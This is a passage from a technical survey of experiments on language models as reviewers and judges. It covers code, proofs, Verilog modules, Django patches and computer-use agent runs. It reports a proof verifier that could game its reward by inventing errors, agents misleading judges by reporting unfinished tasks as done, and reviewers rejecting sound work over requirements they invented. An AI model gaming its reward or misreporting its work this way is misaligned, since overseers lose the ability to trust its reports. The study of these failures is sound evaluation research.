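If a tester runs the exact input the reviewer named and the predicted failure does not occur, the claim is false for that input and environment. A test of this kind disproved the supposed OpenSSL flaw. A vaguer claim is harder to refute, because the tester may have picked the wrong input, library version or configuration.

How much a failed attempt counts depends on how often testing would reproduce the defect if it were real. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is real before the test, *s* the share of real defects that testing reproduces, and *f* the share of false findings for which a test fails anyway. After an unsuccessful attempt, the probability that the finding is real is

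*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose half of the findings are real and testing wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. If testing reproduces 80% of real defects, one failed attempt lowers the probability that a finding is real from 50% to 17%. For timing faults, where testing might reproduce only 30%, the probability falls only to 42%. A pipeline that discards every finding it cannot reproduce will therefore lose many of the defects that are hardest to trigger.

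### A second model checks the claim

When no test settles a finding, another model can check it against the work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, needed such a check to train a model that verifies mathematical proofs. Experts had scored each proof 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier wrote an analysis of the proof and then predicted the score. Its reward, apart from a check on the format, was

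1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

This reward did not depend on the errors the verifier described, so for a proof the experts had scored 0, the verifier could invent an error, predict 0 and earn full reward.

To fix this, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's analyses on whether the reported errors existed and justified the predicted score. They used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. An invented error now lowered the verifier's reward even when the predicted score was right. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so ratings from experts would be stronger evidence.

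Shao and colleagues later used meta-verification to label new proofs without people. They generated several analyses of each proof, then used a vote among several meta-verifications to check each analysis that reported a problem. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses with the lowest score, they gave the proof that score. If it upheld no reported problem, they labeled the proof correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This method removes invented errors well, but it cannot catch an error that every analysis missed.

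Invented or incomplete reasons are common in proof checking. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 888 proofs and counted a rejection as correct only if its reasons agreed with an expert's notes. Under this rule, the share of invalid proofs correctly rejected fell by 12.3 points on average. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, it fell from 73% to 55%, so about a quarter of its rejections of invalid proofs lacked an adequate reason. A model compared the reasons with the expert's notes, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. A meta-verifier in a live pipeline does not have such notes.

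### Sorting warnings from static analysis

Companies have a similar problem with static analysis tools, which look for possible bugs without running the code. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 433 warnings from Tencent's advertising division. Developers and reviewers had ruled that 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms.

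With a basic prompt, four models were 40% to 55% accurate at judging whether warnings were real, below the 76% they would have scored by dismissing every warning. In the best method, further static analysis worked out the conditions the program must meet to reach the suspected failure, and the model judged whether all of them could hold at once. This raised accuracy to 93–94% and removed 94–98% of the false alarms.

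It dismissed between 13 and 26 of the 105 real bugs, a recall of 75% to 88%, which is below the 90% that the company expected. These misses are a good reason to keep people involved. The model's explanations cut the time people needed to check one warning from about 10 minutes to about 3, and Du and colleagues say that even partly wrong explanations helped. The warnings that every method misjudged tended to come from long functions with many conditions. The models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are now old, so current ones may do better.

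### Trusting claims that code is safe

Models check some evidence from tools more carefully than other evidence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to audit C and C++ functions for vulnerabilities, with notes from a static analyser alongside the code. Some notes were deliberately false, listing a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

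False assurances reduced models' detection rate for vulnerable functions by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a replication on seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts toward their claim more than false alarms did, by a mean of 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

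Liu and Gao wanted to find out whether the models were unable to spot false assurances or just did not check for them. They had one of the models, deepseek-chat, check each claim in a separate call.

| Kind of claim | Claims checked | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 251 | 76% |
| False alarm | 428 | 79% |
| True assurance | 203 | 2% |
| True concern | 488 | 45% |

The model could refute most false assurances when it checked them, but during ordinary audits it disputed them in only 28% of its answers, compared with 80% for false alarms. Instructions in the audit prompt did not reliably help, and the most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new functions. Checking claims in a separate call and showing the auditor the refuted ones worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%, though the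 gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

The last row of the table shows that the model refuted 45% of the true concerns. This matters to anyone who uses a model to filter findings, because a reviewer's findings are mostly concerns. The figure probably overstates how many real defects such a filter would discard, since a true concern here is a correct statement that a function does not guarantee something, which is not always a bug. Assurances may also lead the adjudicator to dismiss a real finding, for example when a pipeline passes along a note such as "input already validated" from a tool or another agent.

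### When the adjudicator shares the mistake

A second model's opinion adds little if both models misread the task in the same way. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites Richter and Papadakis, who found that models can settle on the same wrong reading of an unclear task. They identified 12 such tasks by hand in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems.

Suppose a reviewer reports 100 findings, of which 50 are real, and the adjudicator confirms 45 of the real ones. If it also confirms 10 of the false ones, 82% of the confirmed findings are real. If it shares the reviewer's misreading and confirms 30 of the false ones, only 60% are real. The two models would agree more often in the second case, so their agreement is a poor sign of quality.

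Running a test helps when both models make the same mistake about what the code does, but not when the mistake is about what the code should do, because the test will contain the same misreading. Only a source outside both models, such as a fuller specification or the person who wrote the task, can correct that misreading.

### What to leave to a person

Some findings will remain unresolved, and a pipeline should record them that way instead of forcing a "real" or "false" label on them. In Liu and Gao's direct checks, the model marked 14% of the false assurances and 24% of the true concerns as unclear. A person can decide these cases faster if the claim, the relevant requirement and any test output are in one place.

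Who judges a flagged issue also matters. A programmer from another team can say whether a function crashes, but deciding whether Django still had to run on a Python version older than 2.7 requires someone who knew what the project had promised its users.

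## Controlled experiments in which reviewers reject sound work

For RTLReviewBench, the hardware test introduced earlier, Mahmud collected 114 designs, each with a specification, a correct Verilog module and a buggy one. Both modules compile and have the same inputs and outputs, but only the correct one passes the design's tests in a simulator. Code-writing models produced 97 of the buggy modules by getting the task wrong, and engineers added the faults in the other 17 by hand. Each reviewer saw one module at a time and could not run it. Because every design supplies both a correct and a buggy module, a difference between how often reviewers reject correct modules and how often they accept buggy ones cannot be due to the correct modules coming from harder tasks.

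### Twelve reviewers on the same circuits

Together, the 12 models rejected correct modules in 325 of 1,368 cases and missed bugs in 59 of 1,368. The results for seven of them show the range.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Bugs missed (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 0 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 3 | 13 |
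| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 4 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 30 | 47 |

Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, and Llama missed 26%. Most of the difference in accuracy between the models comes from their false rejection rates, which ranged from 2% to 59%.

The pooled ratio of 5.5 false rejections to each missed bug is a poor guide to the best reviewers. The five least accurate models made 252 of the 325 false rejections, while Claude Haiku 5.5 had more missed bugs than false rejections. GPT-4.1 was stricter than Haiku and also worse at telling buggy modules from correct ones, with a *d′* of about 1.9 against 3.9. If 10% of incoming modules were buggy, about 86% of Haiku's rejections would be right, compared with 16% of GPT-4.1's.

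The modules are short, with a median of 22 lines, and most of the tasks come from a public benchmark whose solutions may be in the models' training data. Even the best reviewers would probably do worse on a new and larger design.

### Faulty labels and planted bugs

Mahmud started with 120 designs, on which the models appeared to miss 118 bugs. Six designs accounted for 59 of those misses. Their "buggy" modules did the same job as the correct ones and failed only because of how the simulator handles time. Three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. The other three had correct logic but contained an explicit delay, so their outputs arrived too late for the test's fast clock. Mahmud excluded these six designs, which raised the ratio of false rejections to missed bugs from 2.8 to 5.5.

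Most of the real bugs come from a collection that Zhu and Ranawat (2026) describe in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, and they had the same problem. They gave GPT-5.5 broken modules with their specifications and compared 79 of its repairs with reference designs. In simulation, 51 repairs passed. When Zhu and Ranawat ignored the first clock cycle, 78 passed, and a formal check of equivalence with the reference designs also passed 78. Thus 27 of the 28 apparent failures were sound repairs, and a reviewer that accepted them would have looked lenient when judged against the original simulation results.

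Mahmud also probably labeled one faulty module correct. All 12 reviewers rejected it because it outputs 0 for an input where its specification requires 1, though it passes its tests. If the specification is the standard, 12 of the 325 rejections counted as false were right, including one of Haiku's two.

Mahmud's results also support the earlier suspicion that planted bugs are easier to find than real ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and a mutant, which is a correct module with one small change, such as a swapped operator. Together, the 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 mutants, and 10 of the models missed fewer mutants than real bugs.

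The two exceptions were Gemini 3.8 Flash, which missed one mutant and no real bugs, and GPT-4.1, which missed one of each. Both sets contained the same correct modules, and the models rejected similar shares of them (22% and 21%), so the mutants gave no new information about false alarms.

### Why reviewers rejected correct circuits

Some reviewers misapplied the rules of the language. One correct module multiplies two four-bit numbers by adding shifted copies of `mul_a`. Slightly simplified, it contains these lines:

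```verilog
wire [7:0] temp [0:3];
assign temp[i] = mul_b[i] ? mul_a << i : 'd0;
```

Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with a stated confidence of 0.98, wrongly claiming that the shift cuts the result off at four bits. Verilog widens `mul_a` to the eight bits of `temp[i]` before shifting, so shifting 1100 left by three places correctly gives 01100000. With only four bits, it would give 0000. The model had used a rule for expressions whose width does not depend on the assignment around them.

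Other reviewers invented requirements about latency, resets or coding conventions that were not in the specification. Some rejected modules for using an `assign` statement to drive an output declared as `reg`. Older Verilog does not allow this, but SystemVerilog does, and the modules compiled.

Mahmud sorted the 86 false rejections made by five of the reviewers into four groups. In 38, the reviewer misread details such as bit widths, state encodings or truth tables. Another 30 concerned latency, cycle counts, resets or waveforms, and 15 concerned dialect, unknown values or latches. In the last three, the reviewer contradicted its own verdict. GPT-4.1 mini made 61 of the 86, so the proportions mostly reflect that model's errors.

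Model reviewers also invent requirements in fields other than hardware. Jin and Chen's models rejected correct Python code for inefficiency that no requirement ruled out. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), simple model reviewers repeatedly rejected valid proofs over nonexistent gaps or unexplained standard notation, and they also accepted invalid proofs. An agent that checked each step caught all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. It stopped on the other three because of unstated conventions that really were ambiguous. The sample of 21 proofs is too small to give reliable error rates.

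Reviewers may also lack the code that would show the work is sound. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, gave six models C and C++ functions without the rest of the program. When asked whether a function failed to release a resource, the models flagged 75% of the flawed functions and 73% of the safe ones. A safe function can look flawed if the resource is released elsewhere in the program, so the models had little evidence for telling the two apart. Across 1,468 functions and several kinds of flaw, all six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions and missed the same 37 vulnerable ones.

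### Claims that a feature does not exist

A reviewer can also reject sound work because its knowledge is incomplete. *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested this on 30 Korean texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed the texts under four conditions, including a fresh session. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them with and without the original request. With three runs per text and condition, there were 900 sessions. The study excluded 30 with doubtful records and 14 that failed.

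GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude in a fresh session (F1 of 32% against 29%), but the two found partly different errors. One review from each caught 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. This pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

The reviewers from other model families reported 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. The study attributed 187 of these (9%) to the reviewer's own training data. In 136 of them, the reviewer wrongly reported that a feature or tool did not exist, possibly because it appeared after the model's training data ended. The 9% is a rough estimate because the classification relied on keywords and nobody validated it.

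*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) found the same mistake in a model that judged code updated to use a different programming interface. For patches by the model Codestral, half of the judge's flags for invented functions or arguments were on valid code. The judge also missed eight real inventions, so making it more lenient would not have solved the problem. The paper's own checker, which did not rely on a model's guess, raised no false alarms. A pipeline can often settle such a claim by looking up the function or argument in the installed version.

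### Putting the reason before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and a short reason after it. A language model writes from left to right, so without hidden reasoning it must commit to a verdict before working through the logic. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct, then worked out its truth table and concluded that it was buggy. When the reason came first, the verdict was correct in all 15 cases.

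Mahmud tested the order of the output and an instruction to trace the logic step by step, separately and together, on three models. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Output | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 70% | 72% | 79% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 67% | 69% | 81% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 78% | 82% | 85% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 86% | 84% | 90% |

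Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Tracing the logic after the verdict made the answers much longer and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Tracing it before the verdict raised accuracy by 13 points over the standard prompt.

For the two GPT models, much of this gain came from leniency. With the trace first, GPT-4.1 mini's false rejections fell from 61 to 21, but its missed bugs rose from 3 to 16. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, and its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10. Changing the order alone left *d′* at about 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it from 1.9 to 1.7 for GPT-4.1. Adding the trace raised it to about 2.0 and 2.2, respectively. These values are rough because they depend on a handful of missed bugs. Gemma improved more clearly, with false rejections falling from 44 to 18 and no increase in missed bugs.

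Among 1,000 modules of which 10% are buggy, GPT-4.1 mini would wrongly reject about 316 fewer sound modules and miss about 11 more bugs. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a wrongly rejected module.

Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar difference between models when it stopped judges from explaining themselves before giving their verdicts. On hard comparisons, weaker judges became much less consistent, while the strongest stayed about as consistent or improved, though consistency does not guarantee correct verdicts.

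### Why majority voting failed

Mahmud also asked three models for five verdicts on each module, with some randomness in the sampling, and took the majority. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five verdicts agreed on 93–94% of the modules, so voting could rarely change the result. A model that has the width rule wrong will usually misapply it on every attempt. GPT-5.4's majority verdict was wrong on 38 modules, and on 28 of them it had given the same wrong verdict all five times.

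Stated confidence was no better at filtering out errors among the models that answered briefly. Gemma reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and was wrong on 48.

Voting across different models did somewhat better. The best trio reached 98.2%, but it was chosen after the results were known. Choosing the trio on separate data, which is a fairer test, gave 97.4%, the same as the best single model. Disagreement between models may be more useful for deciding which modules to simulate. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right on 217 of those. One of their two shared errors was the module with the doubtful label. A team could accept the verdicts on which the two models agreed and simulate only the other nine modules.

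### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch most bugs without understanding them. GPT-4.1 found fault with 59% of the correct modules, so it would often reject a buggy one even if it overlooked the bug. Mahmud's audit of the 1,309 correct detections found cases of this. GPT-4.1 failed to name the real defect in 11 buggy modules but still rejected nine of them, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to name it in four and accepted all four.

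In one buggy module, the reset took effect immediately, although the specification required everything to wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected the module because of a legal SystemVerilog assignment and never mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the assignment but also overlooked the reset, the only bug it missed. On the verdict alone, Gemini scored worse than the two GPT models, even though they had made the additional mistake of objecting to legal code.

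Across the 12 models, 75 of the 1,309 correct detections (6%) did not name the real defect. Of these, 50 asserted a false defect, which the human check confirmed in 48 cases, and 23 were too vague to identify any defect. The model judges tended to favour explanations from their own model family, by up to 9 points, so Mahmud used judges from different companies.

Wrong reasons are more common in studies of security flaws. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their patched versions. In 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30%), the model identified the wrong cause. The share is probably higher among detected vulnerabilities alone, because the 2,394 include patched code correctly judged safe, which had no flaw to explain. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless call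 and praised the faulty one as good practice.

The gap between 6% and 30% probably reflects how hard the tasks were for the models. Lu and colleagues used mostly older models, on code that often depended on other functions. Only 53% of all verdicts were right, when guessing would have got about 50% because half of the samples were vulnerable. Newer models still struggle with this kind of code. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 on 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, the models flagged between 38% and 74% of the patched ones.

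Hu and colleagues also had their six models record each memory operation in a fixed format, so that a program could check the reasoning against the code. Mistakes about how an operation changes memory appeared in 39% of the records with right verdicts and the same share of those with wrong ones, so a right verdict from these models was no evidence of sound reasoning. This test is broader than Mahmud's, since a record can contain such a mistake and still name the real flaw.

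## Controlled experiments in which reviewers approve flawed work

In Mahmud's hardware tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed only 4 of 114 bugs. But when Shen and colleagues asked the same model to review patches to Django, it approved more than half of the incorrect ones, no matter how much effort they told it to make. Sonnet and Opus, the larger models in the family, did little better.

### Patches that had already passed their tests

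The patches were coding agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests that people have screened for fairness. A later project, SWE-ABS, derived stronger tests from the official fixes, and these reject 18.6% of the patches that pass the original tests. Shen and colleagues used only patches that had passed the original tests, so the benchmark had counted every wrong patch in their study as a success.

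Each model reviewed all 90 patches (55 wrong and 35 correct) at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
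| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

Opus distinguished correct patches from wrong ones better at higher effort. Its *d′* rose from about 1.1 at low effort to 1.7 at high, while it rejected two correct patches at every level. From low to medium effort, Haiku caught 8 more wrong patches but rejected 5 more correct ones, and its *d′* fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. Its *d′* then rose to 1.2 at high effort. These *d′* values are rough.

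Opus skipped its hidden reasoning in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and approved the patch in all 18, including six wrong ones. Its low false rejection rate at that setting therefore comes partly from approving patches with very little checking.

### What an extra catch costs

For each step up in effort, Shen and colleagues divided the added cost of reviewing all 90 patches by the number of additional wrong patches caught.

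| Step | Opus | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | $0.41 | $0.12 | $0.016 |
| Medium to high | $2.30 | $0.30 | $0.053 |

These prices hold only when 55 of every 90 patches are wrong. By the SWE-ABS tests, about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that base rate, Opus's two steps would cost about $1.50 and $8.40 per extra catch. Haiku's first step would still cost only about 6 cents per extra catch, but for each one it would also reject about five more correct patches, which somebody would have to investigate.

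Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus at medium effort, at about 8% of the cost. The sample is too small to tell whether Haiku is as good as Opus, and it could be much worse or slightly better.

### Noticing a defect and passing it

Across the nine settings, the reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times. They named a specific functional concern in 163 of these reviews, only hedged in 21, and raised no concern in 106. In 111 of the 290, the feedback described the behaviour that makes the patch wrong.

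That last group grew with effort, from 30% of the approvals at low effort to 53% at high, so the reviewers were finding more defects than their verdicts show. If Opus at high effort had rejected every wrong patch whose defect it described, it would have approved 11 of the 55 instead of 25. These results don't establish that a pipeline should reject every patch whose feedback contains a concern. Nobody coded the feedback on correct patches that the reviewers approved, so we don't know how many correct patches such a rule would reject.

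The Anthropic engineer whose evaluator found real problems and then dismissed them seems to have seen the same failure. It also occurs outside code. In *BadScientist* (2025), model reviewers that raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers often still scored them high enough for acceptance.

The prompt gave limited grounds for failing a patch, so a more charitable explanation of the Django approvals is that the reviewers may have judged the behaviour to be outside what the issue asked for. Shen and colleagues did not code which explanation applied. Claude models coded the concerns and defects, and no person checked the coding.

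### How firm the Django results are

Shen and colleagues preregistered only the Opus part of the study, publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main reviews began. Two of the three hypotheses held. Opus approved fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, and medium effort was at most 15 percentage points worse than high. The third hypothesis failed because medium effort cost 20% less than high, not the predicted 30% or more. They replaced the planned hypotheses for Sonnet and Haiku after collecting the data, so those results are exploratory.

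They also rechecked all 90 labels after the reviews and changed 11. They relabeled eight patches from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail of the official fix that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. They relabeled three from correct to wrong. They wrote the relabeling rules before the rescoring, but changing labels once the verdicts are known can still make a reviewer look more accurate than it is. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort approved 55% of the wrong patches instead of 45%, and rejected 5 of 30 correct ones instead of 2 of 35. The decisions on the hypotheses were the same under both sets of labels.

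The bigger doubt is whether all the remaining patches counted as wrong really are. A Claude Opus 5.5 coder judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55, did not require it for 32 and was unclear for 14. The other three fail no test. Without the 32, high-effort Opus approved 8 of 23 patches, Sonnet 9 and Haiku 11. These approval rates are still high, but with so few patches left, the improvement from low to high effort no longer reaches the study's threshold for significance in any model.

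Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes in training. Given only the text of the issues, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines that did not appear in that text. This did not seem to help it review patches. At medium effort, Opus approved 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it reproduced in full, compared with 27% where it reproduced only part. It may have approved patches that resembled the memorized fix, or those issues may have been harder to review.

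Shen, who paid for the experiments, develops Trust My Bot, a system that sends every push through a model reviewer. Shen therefore has an interest in which settings look worth paying for, but little to gain from reporting that none of them is a strong gate.

### Wrong feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme leniency, which they call agreeableness bias. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

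Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These misses barely lower overall accuracy because so little of the feedback was invalid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the least of any judge. Its *d′*, which measures how well it told valid feedback from invalid, is about 1.07. A judge that accepted 96% of valid items and caught 25% of invalid ones would have a *d′* of 1.08, so Gemini was stricter than such a judge but no better at telling the two kinds of feedback apart.

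Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one is a minority veto, which marks a piece of feedback invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges label it invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items, so no voting rule could have caught those.

The other remedy corrects the overall estimate of a model's quality. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback will call 90% of a model's feedback valid when only 70% is. Jain and colleagues used the shares the judges called valid to estimate the true share for every model and both rates for every judge at once, with the human labels anchoring the fit. With labels for five models, the largest error in estimating the true share for the sixth averaged 1.2 percentage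 points, compared with 2.8 points for the best minority veto. With no labels, the largest error from the fit was 15.8 points.

This correction estimates how many items are bad without identifying them, so it helps someone choosing between models but not a reviewer that must accept or reject individual changes.

The judges, which include GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, are now old. The prompt may also have encouraged leniency, since the feedback item in its worked example is labeled "valid".

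### Unfinished computer tasks accepted as done

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. Three people labeled each of 1,019 runs as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. Each judge saw the instruction, the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and had no tools.

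The judges accepted three failed runs for every successful run they rejected, or about two for the strongest judges. This is partly because 57% of the runs had failed, so even a judge with equal error rates on failed and successful runs would have a ratio of 1.3 to one. Accepting an unfinished task as done was every judge's most common error and made up two thirds of all errors.

The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, 23% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7 points on average. Changing the screenshots altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning a judge with some randomness did. An agent that stops early and reports success can therefore easily mislead a judge that depends on the text. Reliance on the agent's account cannot explain the Django approvals, because Shen and colleagues withheld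 the messages of the agents that wrote the patches.

Some judges erred more toward strictness. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 19% of successful runs and accepted 13% of failed ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge overall, was nearly balanced, at 9% and 11%. But on 284 especially hard runs, most of which had divided the human annotators, it was right only 70% of the time, no better than rejecting every run, since 70% of them had failed. A majority vote of the top three judges raised accuracy by only about a point, because they tended to be wrong about the same runs.

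### Inflated ratings for papers

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by 12 models with those of human reviewers for 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences. Both groups used a ten-point scale. Most models gave higher ratings than the humans. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were higher by an average of 1.5 points for ICLR 2023 and 2.4 points for NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4, however, rated papers about half a point lower than the humans did for both ICLR years, and GPT-5.4-mini gave lower ratings than the humans in all three sets of papers.

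The models overrated weaker papers in particular. Any rater whose scores only loosely follow quality would do this to some extent, rating weak papers too high and strong papers too low. *PRISM* (2026) found signs of this problem. Human reviewers criticised rejected papers more severely than accepted ones, while the models' criticisms hardly differed between the two groups. GPT-5.4's low ratings therefore show that it is strict, but not that it can tell good papers from bad. Human ratings are also imperfect, so a model that differs from them is not necessarily wrong.

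### Why the direction of error changes

The table compares some of these results with the hardware tests, in which most reviewers erred by rejecting sound work.

| Work under review | Reviewer | Tools | Flawed work approved | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware modules | Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 4% | 2% |
| Hardware modules | GPT-5.4 | No | 4% | 29% |
| Django patches | Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | Yes | 51% | 11% |
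| Feedback on student code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 47% | 16% |
| Computer tasks | GPT-5.4 | No | 13% | 13% |
| Computer tasks | GPT-4o | No | 31% | 3% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how visible the flaws are. The buggy circuits, like the buggy Python functions that Jin and Chen used, are mostly short programs, and the code contains nearly everything needed to find the bug. A test suite had already removed the more obvious failures from the wrong Django patches.

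Subtler flaws can make a reviewer look lenient even if its standard stays the same. On hardware, Haiku had a *d′* of 3.9 and rejected 2% of correct modules. On Django, at high effort, its *d′* was only 1.2. With a cut-off that still rejected 2% of correct patches, it would have approved 82% of the wrong ones. Instead, it approved 51% of the wrong patches and rejected 11% of the correct ones, so by this measure it was stricter on Django than on hardware. The calculation assumes that Haiku rates sound patches as highly as sound circuits, which may not be true.

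OSReward shows a similar effect within one experiment. GPT-4o accepted 31% of failed runs in the full set and 83% in the hard set, while the share of successful runs it rejected rose only from 3% to 9%.

Django reviewers described the defect in 111 of their approvals, so visibility cannot explain those approvals, and the standard for rejection matters more. The Django prompt allowed reviewers to excuse defects that did not matter. Mahmud's prompt warned reviewers not to assume that valid syntax meant working code, and Jin and Chen asked only whether the code met the requirement. In all three studies, the direction of the errors is consistent with the prompt's wording.

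Prompt wording explains other results less well. Haiku rejected only 2% of correct modules under Mahmud's wary prompt. Most judges in OSReward were lenient even though their prompt required them to fail any answer that the agent had not obtained or verified on the machine. None of these studies reviewed the same work under both a prompt that excuses minor defects and one that does not, so they cannot show how much the wording contributed.

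Tools probably help explain why the Django reviewers rejected so few correct patches. In 216 of their 232 rejections, they cited either an input and its output or a command they had run and its result. Only one of their 27 rejections of correct patches claimed a defect that does not occur, while 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. Mahmud's reviewers could not run anything, and they often reported faults that a simulator would have ruled out.

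Tools should also help reviewers find flaws, so they are unlikely to have caused the Django approvals. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a judge that saw only the record of a run with a verifier that could also inspect files and databases on the device. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. With access to the device, false acceptances fell from 15% to 8% on phone tasks and from 28% to 14% on desktop tasks. The verifier declined to decide in about a fifth of cases. These counted as rejections, which alone would lower false acceptances. But on the phone tasks it also approved more of the successful runs (88% against 70%), so it was better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

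A reviewer without tools can be lenient. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), the model behind each customer-service agent checked the agent's finished work using only the last eight messages, with no access to the database. The models approved 39% of the failed cases and rejected 17% of the correct ones. Some of that leniency may have arisen because each model was judging its own work.

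Contestable labels explain only part of the leniency measured on Django. Excluding the 32 patches with doubtful labels lowers Opus's false acceptance rate at high effort from 45% to 35%, which is still about six times its false rejection rate. Leniency also appears in OSReward, where people checked the labels far more thoroughly.

Model family affects how strict a reviewer is compared with others on the same task, but the same model can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers severely and rejected many correct circuits, yet on computer tasks it was as likely to accept a failed run as to reject a successful one. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 20% of failed runs in OSReward and rejected 3% of successful ones. When it judged phone tasks from the record alone in the other experiment, it accepted 15% of failures and rejected 30% of successes.

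When a team sends a reviewer only changes that pass its tests, the reviewer is in much the same position as those in the Django study. Any flaws in these changes are ones the tests missed, so a false acceptance rate measured on bugs that ordinary tests catch will probably be far too low.

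## Experiments that make reviewers stricter or more lenient

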